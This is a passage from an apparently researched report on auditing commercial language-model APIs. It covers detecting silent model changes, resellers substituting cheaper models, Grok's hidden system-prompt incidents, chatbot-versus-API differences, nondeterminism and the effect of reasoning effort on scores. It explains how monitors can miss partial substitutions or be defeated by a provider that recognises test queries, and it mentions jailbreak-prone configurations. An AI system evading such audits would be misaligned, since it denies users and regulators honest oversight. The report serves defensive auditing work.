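| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | at least 65% |
| Hyperbolic | 1.8 | 0 | at least 19% |
| DeepSeek | 0.1 | 0 | too little data |

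The last column applies the same formula to each provider, with 95% bounds for providers that had no changes. The results differ between providers, so the pooled figure of 42% is a poor guide to any particular endpoint. If OpenAI's endpoints had changed at the pooled rate, the chance of seeing no changes would have been about 0.3%. Chutes alone supplied 30% of the observation time, so a study with a different mix of providers would have produced a different average. The estimates for Azure and Crusoe are based on only one or two changes each and could easily be far off.

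The formula also assumes that changes are independent, which they probably are not. A host that upgrades its software may alter many endpoints on the same day. Two of the 37 changes count twice, because they appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model.

The same model can be stable at one host and change often at another. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, a system that sends an endpoint 800 short requests every few hours. It converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how far the new set is from a baseline set. To limit false alarms, it reports a change only when the combined evidence from successive tests passes a threshold. In November 2025, the researchers monitored several hosts of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company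 Moonshot. The system detected no change in Moonshot's own endpoint, but nearly every new measurement of DeepInfra's triggered an alarm. An endpoint like DeepInfra's may not have a stable version that changes only occasionally.

### Border inputs for APIs that return only text

Logprob tracking works only where the provider returns logprobs. When Chauvin and colleagues tried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 API providers, 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned logprobs. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek supplied up to 20 logprobs per token, while Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon Bedrock supplied none.

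For the other endpoints, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts that leave the model almost exactly undecided between two first tokens. They call these border inputs, and their method B3IT. A simplified case with only two candidate tokens shows why such prompts are useful. If the scores of the two tokens differ by *d*, the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability

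1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*T*))

where *T* is the temperature. When the scores are tied, each token comes up half the time at any temperature above zero. Now suppose an update shifts one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the probability moves from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need a huge sample to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it jumps to 99.995%, and a handful of answers will show the difference. A prompt with a clear favourite behaves in the opposite way. At low temperature the model gives the same token before and after the update, so the prompt detects nothing. The paper proves a general version of this result: as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit at a tie and vanishes everywhere else.

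Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round the scores, and small numerical fluctuations on the servers can tip a near-tie either way. A tester can therefore find border inputs by trial and error. B3IT sends thousands of very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It samples each of these 50 times as a reference. From then on, it sends five border inputs three times each and checks whether the mix of answers has shifted.

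On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The nearest competitor that needs only text, a version of model equality testing at temperature 0, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. B3IT also found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. It failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because they hide the model's reasoning, including the first token it produces. Other services that hide reasoning would pose the same problem.

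The researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. That is about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the pooled rate from the logprob study. The two studies covered different endpoints and defined a change differently, which is another reason not to rely on a single average.

Together AI's changelog confirms one of the eight. On 29 January, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model twice the size. In the blog post *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin describes the redirection as silent, "though with a public announcement". It was not a silent update in the sense used here, because Together had published the date and the new model's name. But a program that requested the old model would have kept receiving answers without an error, and a researcher who didn't read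 the changelog could have published results under the wrong model's name.

### Checking a host against a trusted copy

Comparing an endpoint with its own past cannot show whether it served the right model to begin with. If the weights are public, a tester can find out by running the model and comparing its outputs with the endpoint's. The comparison has to be statistical, because matching answers word for word does not work. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on their own machines, always choosing the most likely token, and put the same 100 questions to commercial hosts. The complete set of outputs never matched exactly.

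Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send the API 100 prompts from real chatbot conversations, once each, and generate 100 answers to every prompt with their own copy of the model. They score each answer by how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens its tokens fall, then rank the API's answer among the copy's 100. If the API is serving the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. Answers from a different model tend to contain tokens the copy rates as less likely, which bunches the ranks towards one end.

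The test needs only one API call per prompt, and its questions look like ordinary traffic. The researchers simulated a host that sends a fraction of requests to an altered model, and averaged the test's statistical power over fractions from zero to one. Average power was at least 0.86 against hidden system prompts designed to break a model's safety rules. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit quantization and was 0.13 or less against 8-bit quantization, so a host could switch to 8-bit weights with little risk of detection. On live services, the test found that Llama 3.2 3B differed clearly from the reference at two hosts, Nebius and Novita.

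Cai and colleagues found that other methods also struggle to detect quantization. Earlier work had trained a text classifier that could tell different models apart about 98% of the time. When Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to separate models from their own quantized versions, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. Benchmarks did little better. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% when quantized. A difference that small may not matter for a claim about average capability, but a quantized model could still behave differently on the rarer prompts that matter for a safety test, and a benchmark average would not show it.

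The rank-based test requires a trusted copy of the model, so outsiders cannot use it on GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose weights are secret. They can instead compare the current outputs of the provider's endpoint with its earlier ones, or with outputs from another company that claims to serve the same model.

### Resellers of closed models

Many researchers access closed models through resellers, which say they forward requests to the provider. Some resellers charge less than the provider or operate in countries where the provider does not sell access. A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model can keep the difference in price.

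*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 academic papers, and audited three of them in depth. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. With one popular jailbreak, Gemini's answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety study that used a reseller would have understated the risk.

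To find out which models the resellers were serving, the researchers used LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and matches the answers to a library of known models. On 11 of 24 endpoints (45.83%), LLMmap identified a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The researchers also tested LLMmap on endpoints where they knew which model was running. When an endpoint served the model it claimed to, LLMmap falsely reported a mismatch only 3% of the time. At that rate, we would expect fewer than one false report among the 24 endpoints.

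The 11 mismatches warrant some caution. In four of them, LLMmap matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make that substitution. LLMmap can also raise false alarms when an endpoint's settings change but its model doesn't. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on endpoints that served the right model with different system prompts, temperatures or added documents. LLMmap raised a false alarm in 19 of 30 trials, and model equality testing did so in 29 of 30. If resellers add their own instructions, some of the 11 mismatches could also be false alarms. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that a match does not prove which model is running or show that the operator intended to deceive.

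Those 29 alarms were false only as evidence that the weights had changed. A different system prompt changes the distribution of answers, so model equality testing correctly detected a difference between P and Q. A regulator who wants to know whether the served system has changed would want that alarm, but a customer who suspects a reseller of swapping models would not.

Fang and colleagues designed their own test for whether a reseller has substituted another model. They ask about obscure facts, typically numbers, and keep the questions to which the genuine model always gives the same answer, whether right or wrong. Other models tend to answer differently, and changing the tone or temperature rarely affects a remembered number. The test counts how often the reseller's answers differ from the stored ones, and raises an alarm only if they differ more often than the genuine model's answers differ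 from each other. In the same set of trials, it raised no false alarms in the 30 without a substitution and caught all 60 substitutions. The researchers chose the conditions for a comparison that included their own method, so independent replication would be useful.

The test flagged seven of 28 reseller endpoints, and six of those seven sold Claude models. Cheaper endpoints seemed more likely to be flagged. Seven resellers offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged five of the cheap versions but only one of the expensive ones. Auditing GPT-6 Astra with this method costs about $0.67.

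A still cheaper test is to ask a model to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices helps to identify them. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask five such questions 50 times each, at a cost of between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. The method separated 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, even from others in the same family. But with some models, a minor change to the settings triggered an alarm although the model was the same.

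### From an alarm to a cause

Some alarms come from trivial changes in how a service formats its output. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, the Hamming test rejected equality in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. Once they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. In the logprob study, one alarm at Chutes came from a change in how the service spelled out its tokens, although the probabilities had not changed.

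Other alarms have a real cause that only the provider can identify. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at a host called Parasail. The company confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another supplier's hardware. If Parasail had declined to comment, as Lambda and Nebius did, outsiders could not have told whether the cause was new weights, a new system prompt or a fault.

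The tests can also miss important changes. A safety classifier acts only on the prompts it flags, and it is unlikely to flag the letter "x". A provider could therefore tighten or remove its filters without a logprob monitor detecting the change. An auditor who measured how often a model gives harmful answers still has to repeat that measurement, with the same harmful prompts, to know whether the rate has changed.

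Changes that affect only some requests are also hard to detect. Cai and colleagues mixed a quantized model's answers with the original's and found that model equality testing did no better than chance when 20% came from the quantized model. Fang and colleagues' method does better when the substitute is a cheap model, but in simulations it reached a 95% detection rate only once 15% to 34% of requests went to the substitute. Anthropic's routing fault only just reached that range in its worst hour, so a monitor running at the time could well have missed it.

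All of these methods assume that the endpoint treats test queries like any others. A provider that recognised test queries could handle them differently, and the results would then not apply to ordinary traffic. Using everyday questions, like those of Zhu and colleagues, or regularly replacing the questions makes this harder but not impossible. Providers can also make monitoring more expensive without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, requests sent through OpenRouter to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began to require at least 16 tokens of output. This ended one-token monitoring there, although OpenAI's own API still allowed it.

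Chauvin asks providers to disclose every change, however small, to their models or infrastructure, and to return logprobs, especially for open-weight and older models. He limits the request for logprobs because they can help a competitor copy a model, which is a serious concern for the most advanced ones. Even if providers agreed, outsiders might therefore have to monitor the newest closed models from their text output alone.

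## Undisclosed system prompts: Grok and the gap between chatbot and API

A company can change its chatbot without changing its API, and an API monitor can't detect such a change. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sells API access to its Grok models. It also runs a Grok chatbot and an account called @grok, which answers posts on Musk's social network X. Three times in 2025, a change to Grok's hidden instructions altered what Grok told the public.

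### February, May and July 2025

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. Within a week, users asked it who spread the most misinformation, with a setting switched on that displays the model's reasoning. The reasoning mentioned an instruction not to name Donald Trump or Elon Musk. One user then got hold of the wording, which was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025) reports that its staff reproduced the behaviour once, but that by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again.

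Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an xAI employee, formerly at OpenAI, for adding the line without asking anyone. He said that xAI removed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that "the system is working as it should" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) adds that xAI's review had missed the line before a larger update went live.

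The second change came on 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. For a few hours, @grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa under posts on other subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a case where a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its review process. The company promised further checks and began posting Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

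At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that feeds into @grok, which put a set of outdated instructions back into use. The bot praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. xAI ran experiments, including ablations (removing parts of the instructions to see what changes), and traced the behaviour to three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were instructions to reflect the tone and context of a post and to reply "just like a human". The company concluded that these lines had led the bot to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

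Anyone on X could see the replies, but outsiders could not check that explanation. xAI had made other changes to the prompt in the same days, and only xAI could run the bot again with each line removed in turn. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported on a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints are biased. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes the outburst to another instruction, to be "politically incorrect".

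### Why a test of the API would probably have missed them

Every answer depends partly on the system prompt, so an edit to it can affect replies on any subject. That is probably why an instruction about South Africa affected replies about baseball. Changing the prompt requires no training and can take effect with the next request, so a provider can do it in minutes and keep the same model name. In the earlier notation, *s* changes while *w* stays fixed, which produces a different served system.

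A system prompt can greatly affect a model's safety results. SplxAI, a security company, found Grok 4 remarkably easy to jailbreak without a system prompt. With a basic one, the model scored 98.81% on the company's safety tests. SplxAI sells a product that strengthens system prompts, so it had an interest in finding a big difference.

The May and July changes affected the instructions of the @grok bot, which developers do not go through when they call xAI's API. The best evidence on what they get instead comes from a New York Times experiment that The Decoder describes. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the API, each time adding a system prompt that xAI had used on a particular date. One question was whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" when given the prompt of 16 May, but named the left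 when given one from July.

By 11 July, the prompt changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The reporters also tested a business version that runs without these prompts, and its answers were much more neutral. A tester who called the API in May or July without the chatbot's prompt would probably have received similarly neutral answers and reported no problem.

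It is less clear whether an API test would have caught the February case. The Decoder reports that the line was among Grok's search instructions, so a test would have caught it only if API requests received the same instructions.

Chauvin and colleagues cite the three incidents as a reason to monitor APIs, but their method would probably have missed at least two of them if applied to xAI's API. A monitor on X itself would have needed to check often, since the May incident lasted only a few hours and a daily test could easily have missed it. If xAI's explanation of the July incident is correct, the worst replies came in threads that already contained extremist posts, so a neutral question asked on its own might have received a normal answer.

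The Times could recreate past versions of Grok because it had the old prompts, but this works only if the API offers the same model as the chatbot. In August 2026, the API offered a newer model than the chatbot did. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists the API among the places where Grok 4.6 was available, and says the company would add the model to the website, the mobile apps and X "at a later date".

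### ChatGPT and its API, with and without search

The Grok incidents were brief and extreme. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, measured how far a chatbot and its API differ in an ordinary week. They chose GPT-5.3 Instant, then the default model for people using ChatGPT without logging in, and the API alias that OpenAI documents as its counterpart. (No provider names the exact snapshot behind its chatbot, so the two may not have matched perfectly.)

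The researchers took 198 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test covering seven areas of safety. One BBQ question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. With web search off, they asked every question three times through the API and three times on the website, then did the same with search on, which gave 4,812 answers. They added no system prompt and left the API's settings at their defaults because they wanted to test each product as it comes.

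| | API, no search | Chatbot, no search | API, search | Chatbot, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ: correct answers | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench: correct answers | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |
| BBQ: questions with inconsistent answers | 13.1% | 14.7% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| SafetyBench: questions with inconsistent answers | 6.4% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

With search off, the chatbot scored nearly three percentage points below the API on both tests, though the gap on BBQ could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap across three companies. The paper says that chatbot answers to SafetyBench were "roughly half as likely" to be correct, but this confuses odds with probability. The chatbot answered 85.9% of the questions correctly, and the API 88.5%.

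Search had a larger effect, lowering accuracy in all four comparisons. On SafetyBench, it lowered the API's accuracy so much that the chatbot scored higher. An evaluator who tested the API with search off and applied the result to ChatGPT with search on would have overstated accuracy by four points on SafetyBench and six on BBQ.

The model sometimes changed its answer when asked the same question again, so some disagreement between the API and the chatbot is random. To account for this, the researchers also compared repeated answers from the same source. On SafetyBench without search, two API answers to the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time, two chatbot answers 8.2%, and an API answer and a chatbot answer 10.3%. Switching between the API and the chatbot therefore adds some disagreement, but most of the 10.3% would occur anyway.

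The API and the chatbot differed much more in their sources. With search on, only 4% of the web pages cited for a given question were cited by both. Some of that gap may also be randomness, since a repeated search can return different pages, but an API test is still a poor guide to which sources ChatGPT's users see. The explanations differed too. On SafetyBench without search, 39.1% of API answers gave only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% of chatbot answers, a difference that wouldn't affect the score on a benchmark that grades only the option.

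The results on safety behaviour are limited. The model refused only six times, on four BBQ questions, and never refused any of them on all three attempts. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. The principle is fair, but six refusals are little evidence for it, and multiple-choice questions about stereotypes rarely call for a refusal. The attacks by Steel and colleagues, which succeeded more often through OpenAI's API than in the ChatGPT app, provide more evidence about harmful requests.

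The study also does not establish what caused the differences. The website may have used a different system prompt, search tool, filter or model snapshot, and the researchers could not vary these one at a time. To collect the answers, they had to automate browser sessions and send them through rotating proxies, whereas an API test needs only a short script. This extra work helps explain why most evaluators test the API.

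### Published prompts and the prompt in use

If a provider publishes its chatbot's system prompt, testers can add it to their API requests, as the Times did with Grok. This removes one of the differences between the chatbot and the API. In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were two of the few major companies that published their system prompts, according to The Verge's report *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

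xAI describes its public GitHub collection as prompts for its chat assistant and for the @grok bot. Anthropic publishes dated prompts for the Claude website and apps, and keeps the old ones available. These records show how often a prompt can change while the model's name stays the same. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, for example, has an entry for 24 July 2026 in Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the French edition of its documentation, and one for 9 November in the Indonesian edition, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026).

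Anthropic's record is incomplete, however. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer covered when Claude may end an abusive conversation. Claude could still describe such rules, and told him they came from extra blocks of instructions that depend on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic has since confirmed the main point. By late November, it had explained in *System prompts* that it publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. A tester therefore can't use the published text to recreate Claude with search on. Willison also notes, with regret, that Anthropic publishes no prompts for Claude Code and Cowork.

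Whether the provider also adds its own instructions to API requests depends on the company. According to Anthropic's documentation, updates to its chatbot prompts do not apply to the API. The chatbot prompt for Fable 5.1 has a new section that forbids Claude to reproduce song lyrics and another that forbids it to explain how to make illegal drugs. An auditor who tests either behaviour through the API tests the model without those sections, and may find it more likely to comply than the chatbot.

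OpenAI adds text to some API requests, such as the date that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues noticed with GPT-5.1. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, had already found the same with GPT-5, even when he supplied his own system prompt. The Times experiment suggests that xAI did not add the X bot's political instructions to API requests in 2025, but xAI may have added others.

Publishing a prompt also doesn't prove that the provider is using it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison pointed out that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July incident appears nowhere in the history of its published prompts. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged the company to update the collection automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. That would prevent forgotten updates, but it might not have caught the July fault, because the old instructions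 came in through other code. To be sure of catching such a fault, xAI would have to record the complete text the model receives, including everything xAI's software adds.

Outsiders can ask the chatbot to recite its prompt. This exposed the February instruction, but the answer may be wrong or incomplete. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version at the time, it replied that it was unable to show the prompt. Willison first took this as a sign of secrecy, then learned that it might be a display error. Another user got it to produce a prompt, but Willison warned that the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4's prompt by searching the web.

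A more reliable check is to give the API the published prompt and compare its answers with the chatbot's, using the two-sample tests described earlier. If the answers match closely, an important undisclosed instruction is less likely, at least on the subjects tested. If they differ, the cause could still be the search tool, a filter or a different model snapshot rather than an undisclosed instruction.

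### Reasons for secrecy

In February 2025, Grok's prompt included an instruction never to display it, even as Babuschkin was praising xAI for keeping its prompts open. According to The Decoder, he said the instruction was meant to keep the prompt from slipping into answers by accident. That is a sensible reason for a chatbot not to recite its prompt mid-conversation, but a company can still post the prompt on its website.

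A provider might also fear that attackers will use the prompt's wording to get round its rules. The SplxAI results partly support this concern, since they suggest that Grok 4 relied heavily on its system prompt for safety. But secrecy has not worked well as a defence. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, analysed a copy from a public collection of leaked prompts, five days after Willison noted that parts were missing from the official version. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that Grok's website revealed the instructions for several of its characters, including a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. Determined attackers can often get the text anyway, while an auditor who relies on a leaked copy cannot be sure that it is genuine or current.

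Competition is a stronger reason to withhold system prompts. A company may spend months refining instructions for search and other tools that a rival could copy in an afternoon. Anthropic publishes its core prompt but not its tool instructions, possibly for this reason. This only justifies hiding the text from competitors, though, and a provider could still give a regulator the complete prompts in confidence, with a record of when each was in use.

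## Sampling settings and reasoning effort: one model, many scores

A tester who has the complete system prompt and knows that the provider has changed nothing can still get two different answers to the same question. The system deliberately picks tokens at random, and rounding on the servers adds variation that the tester usually cannot switch off. Newer models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and changing it can affect a score more than switching to a different model.

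### Temperature and seeds

The temperature *T* affects how often unlikely answers appear, because the system picks each token with probability proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the token's score. Temperature 0 makes a test easier to repeat, but it can hide rare failures. Suppose a harmful request leaves only two plausible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer, and the refusal's score is higher by 2. The model starts the harmful answer 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, 1.8% of the time at 0.5, and never at 0. A safety test at temperature 0 would find no failures on this prompt, while people using a product that runs at 1 would get the harmful answer about one time in eight.

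A tester can also try to repeat the random choices by fixing the seed, the number from which a computer generates its "random" sequence. With the same seed and probabilities, the system picks the same tokens at any temperature. OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023, along with a "fingerprint" in each response that identified the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration. It promised only that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint matched. Microsoft warns in its guide to the feature that requests allowing longer answers are generally less repeatable.

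The fingerprint was potentially more useful to auditors than the seed, because it was the provider's own sign that something on the servers had changed. But OpenAI seems to be abandoning seeds. According to a user's post in the developer forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, the company's newer Responses API has no seed setting, and its older Chat Completions API lists the setting as deprecated.

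### Why temperature 0 still varies

Even at temperature 0, where the system always takes the top-scoring token, the same prompt can produce different answers. This happens because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

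Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that the order in which a graphics chip's cores finish their work does not explain the variation in language models' outputs. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip, they got exactly the same result every time. Many engineers had blamed parallel processing because a chip divides a sum among many cores and might add their results in a different order each time, depending on which cores finish first.

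The variation comes from other people's requests, because the number of requests a server processes together in a batch depends on how busy it is. The software can give each core whole sums to compute when the batch is large, but doing so with a small batch would leave cores idle, so it splits each sum across several cores and adds up the partial results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, which is why the logprobs in the monitoring studies fluctuated between identical requests.

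Such differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. But once the model chooses a different token, it continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

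The researchers then rewrote the kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on the chip, so that they always add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with its usual software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after the researchers improved one kernel. They had done little to optimise the code, so engineers could probably reduce the remaining slowdown of about 60%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on this work for SGLang, an open program for serving models.

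In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow down every request, even if few need to be repeatable. A provider could limit the slowdown by running a deterministic mode on separate servers for auditors. But those servers might not have the faults that ordinary users encounter, such as those that affected Claude in August 2025. Repeat runs would also need the same chip and software version, because a change in either can still change the result.

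This numerical noise usually has little effect on a test score. Even the 4% of items that switched when Zahran and colleagues changed the batch size would partly cancel out in an average. The noise matters more when a finding depends on one particular answer. If a regulator quotes a harmful reply and the company cannot reproduce it at temperature 0, that does not show the model never gave it, so a saved record of the original response is better evidence than a second attempt.

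### How many questions a comparison needs

The choice of questions also introduces chance. If a model would answer a share *p* of all questions of a certain kind correctly, and a test contains *n* of them, the standard error of the score (roughly, its typical distance from *p*) is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 70% on 200 questions has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. If two teams each draw their own 200 questions and test the same unchanged model, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times larger, or 4.6 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 9 points, so if one team reports 70% and the other 62%, they cannot rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

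Before starting, a tester can work out how many questions are needed to detect a fall of *d*. For a significance threshold of 5% and a power of 80%, each run needs about

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

questions, where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. Detecting a fall of 5 points from 70% takes about 1,300 questions per run. A test with 200 per run would catch a fall of that size only about one time in five.

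Using the same questions in both runs makes the margin much smaller. When the tester compares each answer with the earlier answer to the same question, differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. The remaining variation comes from questions on which the model gets a different grade when asked again. If these make up 14% of the total, the margin for 200 questions shrinks from 9 points to about 5.

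Asking each question several times shrinks the margin further. With *K* answers per question, the standard error of a single score becomes

SE = √((*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*)

where *B* is the variance due to some questions being harder than others and *W* is the variance between answers to the same question. In this example *W* is 0.07, half of the 14%, and *B* is 0.14. Five answers per question reduce the standard error of one score only from 3.2 points to 2.8, because repetition does nothing about *B*. In a comparison on the same questions, however, *B* drops out, and five answers reduce the margin from about 5 points to 2.3.

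| Fall to detect, from 70% | Different questions in each run | Same questions, one answer each | Same questions, five answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,300 questions | 440 questions | 90 questions |
| 3 points | 3,700 questions | 1,200 questions | 240 questions |
| 2 points | 8,200 questions | 2,700 questions | 550 questions |

Asking 90 questions five times each costs about as much as asking 440 questions once, so repetition is most useful when good questions are scarce, as they often are in safety testing. The last two columns also assume that the fall is spread evenly over the questions. If the model has become much worse at only one kind of task, a 90-question test may include too few questions of that kind to show it.

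Small differences also appear when two organisations try to run the same test. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a set of 89 tasks that a model attempts using a computer's command line. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the benchmark's maintainers measured 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When Anthropic ran the same model with the same supporting software and reasoning setting, it got 83%. With so few tasks, chance could well explain the gap.

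### Reasoning effort

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before they answer. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this they do. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer levels called low, medium, high, xhigh and max on their strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the setting influences the model's behaviour but does not strictly limit tokens, and it affects the visible answer and tool use as well as the hidden reasoning.

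FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, shows how much difference reasoning effort can make. It has 150 programming tasks taken from real open-source projects, with a harder subset called Diamond. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 29.3% on Diamond at xhigh effort, against 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. The card plots scores at other effort levels on a chart. Digital Applied (2026), a technology site, reads the chart as showing Fable 5 rising from roughly 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max. GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% at every level.

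The effort setting moved Fable 5's result by about 19 points, more than the 16-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 at low effort did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 at xhigh, so a comparison that ignores effort could reverse the ranking. GPT-5.5's score stayed flat across effort levels. Because the effect depends on the model, an auditor cannot correct for a missing effort level by adding a standard number of points.

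More effort does not always raise the score. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 43 on medium effort, 47 on high, 50 on xhigh and 49 on max. The drop at max may be chance, but Claude Opus 5 is a clearer example. According to SitePoint, it did best on a newer version of FrontierCode at medium effort, with 53.4% on the main set and 63.6% on an extended one.

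FrontierCode's developer, Cheng-Yuan Lee, told The Decoder that he expected this because the benchmark penalises unnecessary changes to the code. In one task, Opus 5 changed a single character at the lowest setting, which was all the task required, but at xhigh it also rewrote the surrounding code.

Effort also affects behaviour that matters for safety. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* warns that at low effort the model calls search tools less often and answers from memory more often. Anthropic's effort guide says that Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check or stop early at low effort in long agent tasks. An auditor who measures false medical claims at high effort could therefore underestimate the rate in a product that runs at low effort.

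The right effort level depends on the claim. A test of a dangerous capability should try several levels and report the highest score, since an attacker can also try several. But a test of behaviour should use the level the product uses, which may be much lower. Most results for Claude Mythos 5 in the system card used max effort, although the default for developers is high.

Comparisons between companies' models can mix effort levels. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports FrontierCode 2.0 scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 at xhigh effort and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. A reader can't tell from these scores alone how much of the 8-point gap comes from the difference in models and how much from the difference in effort.

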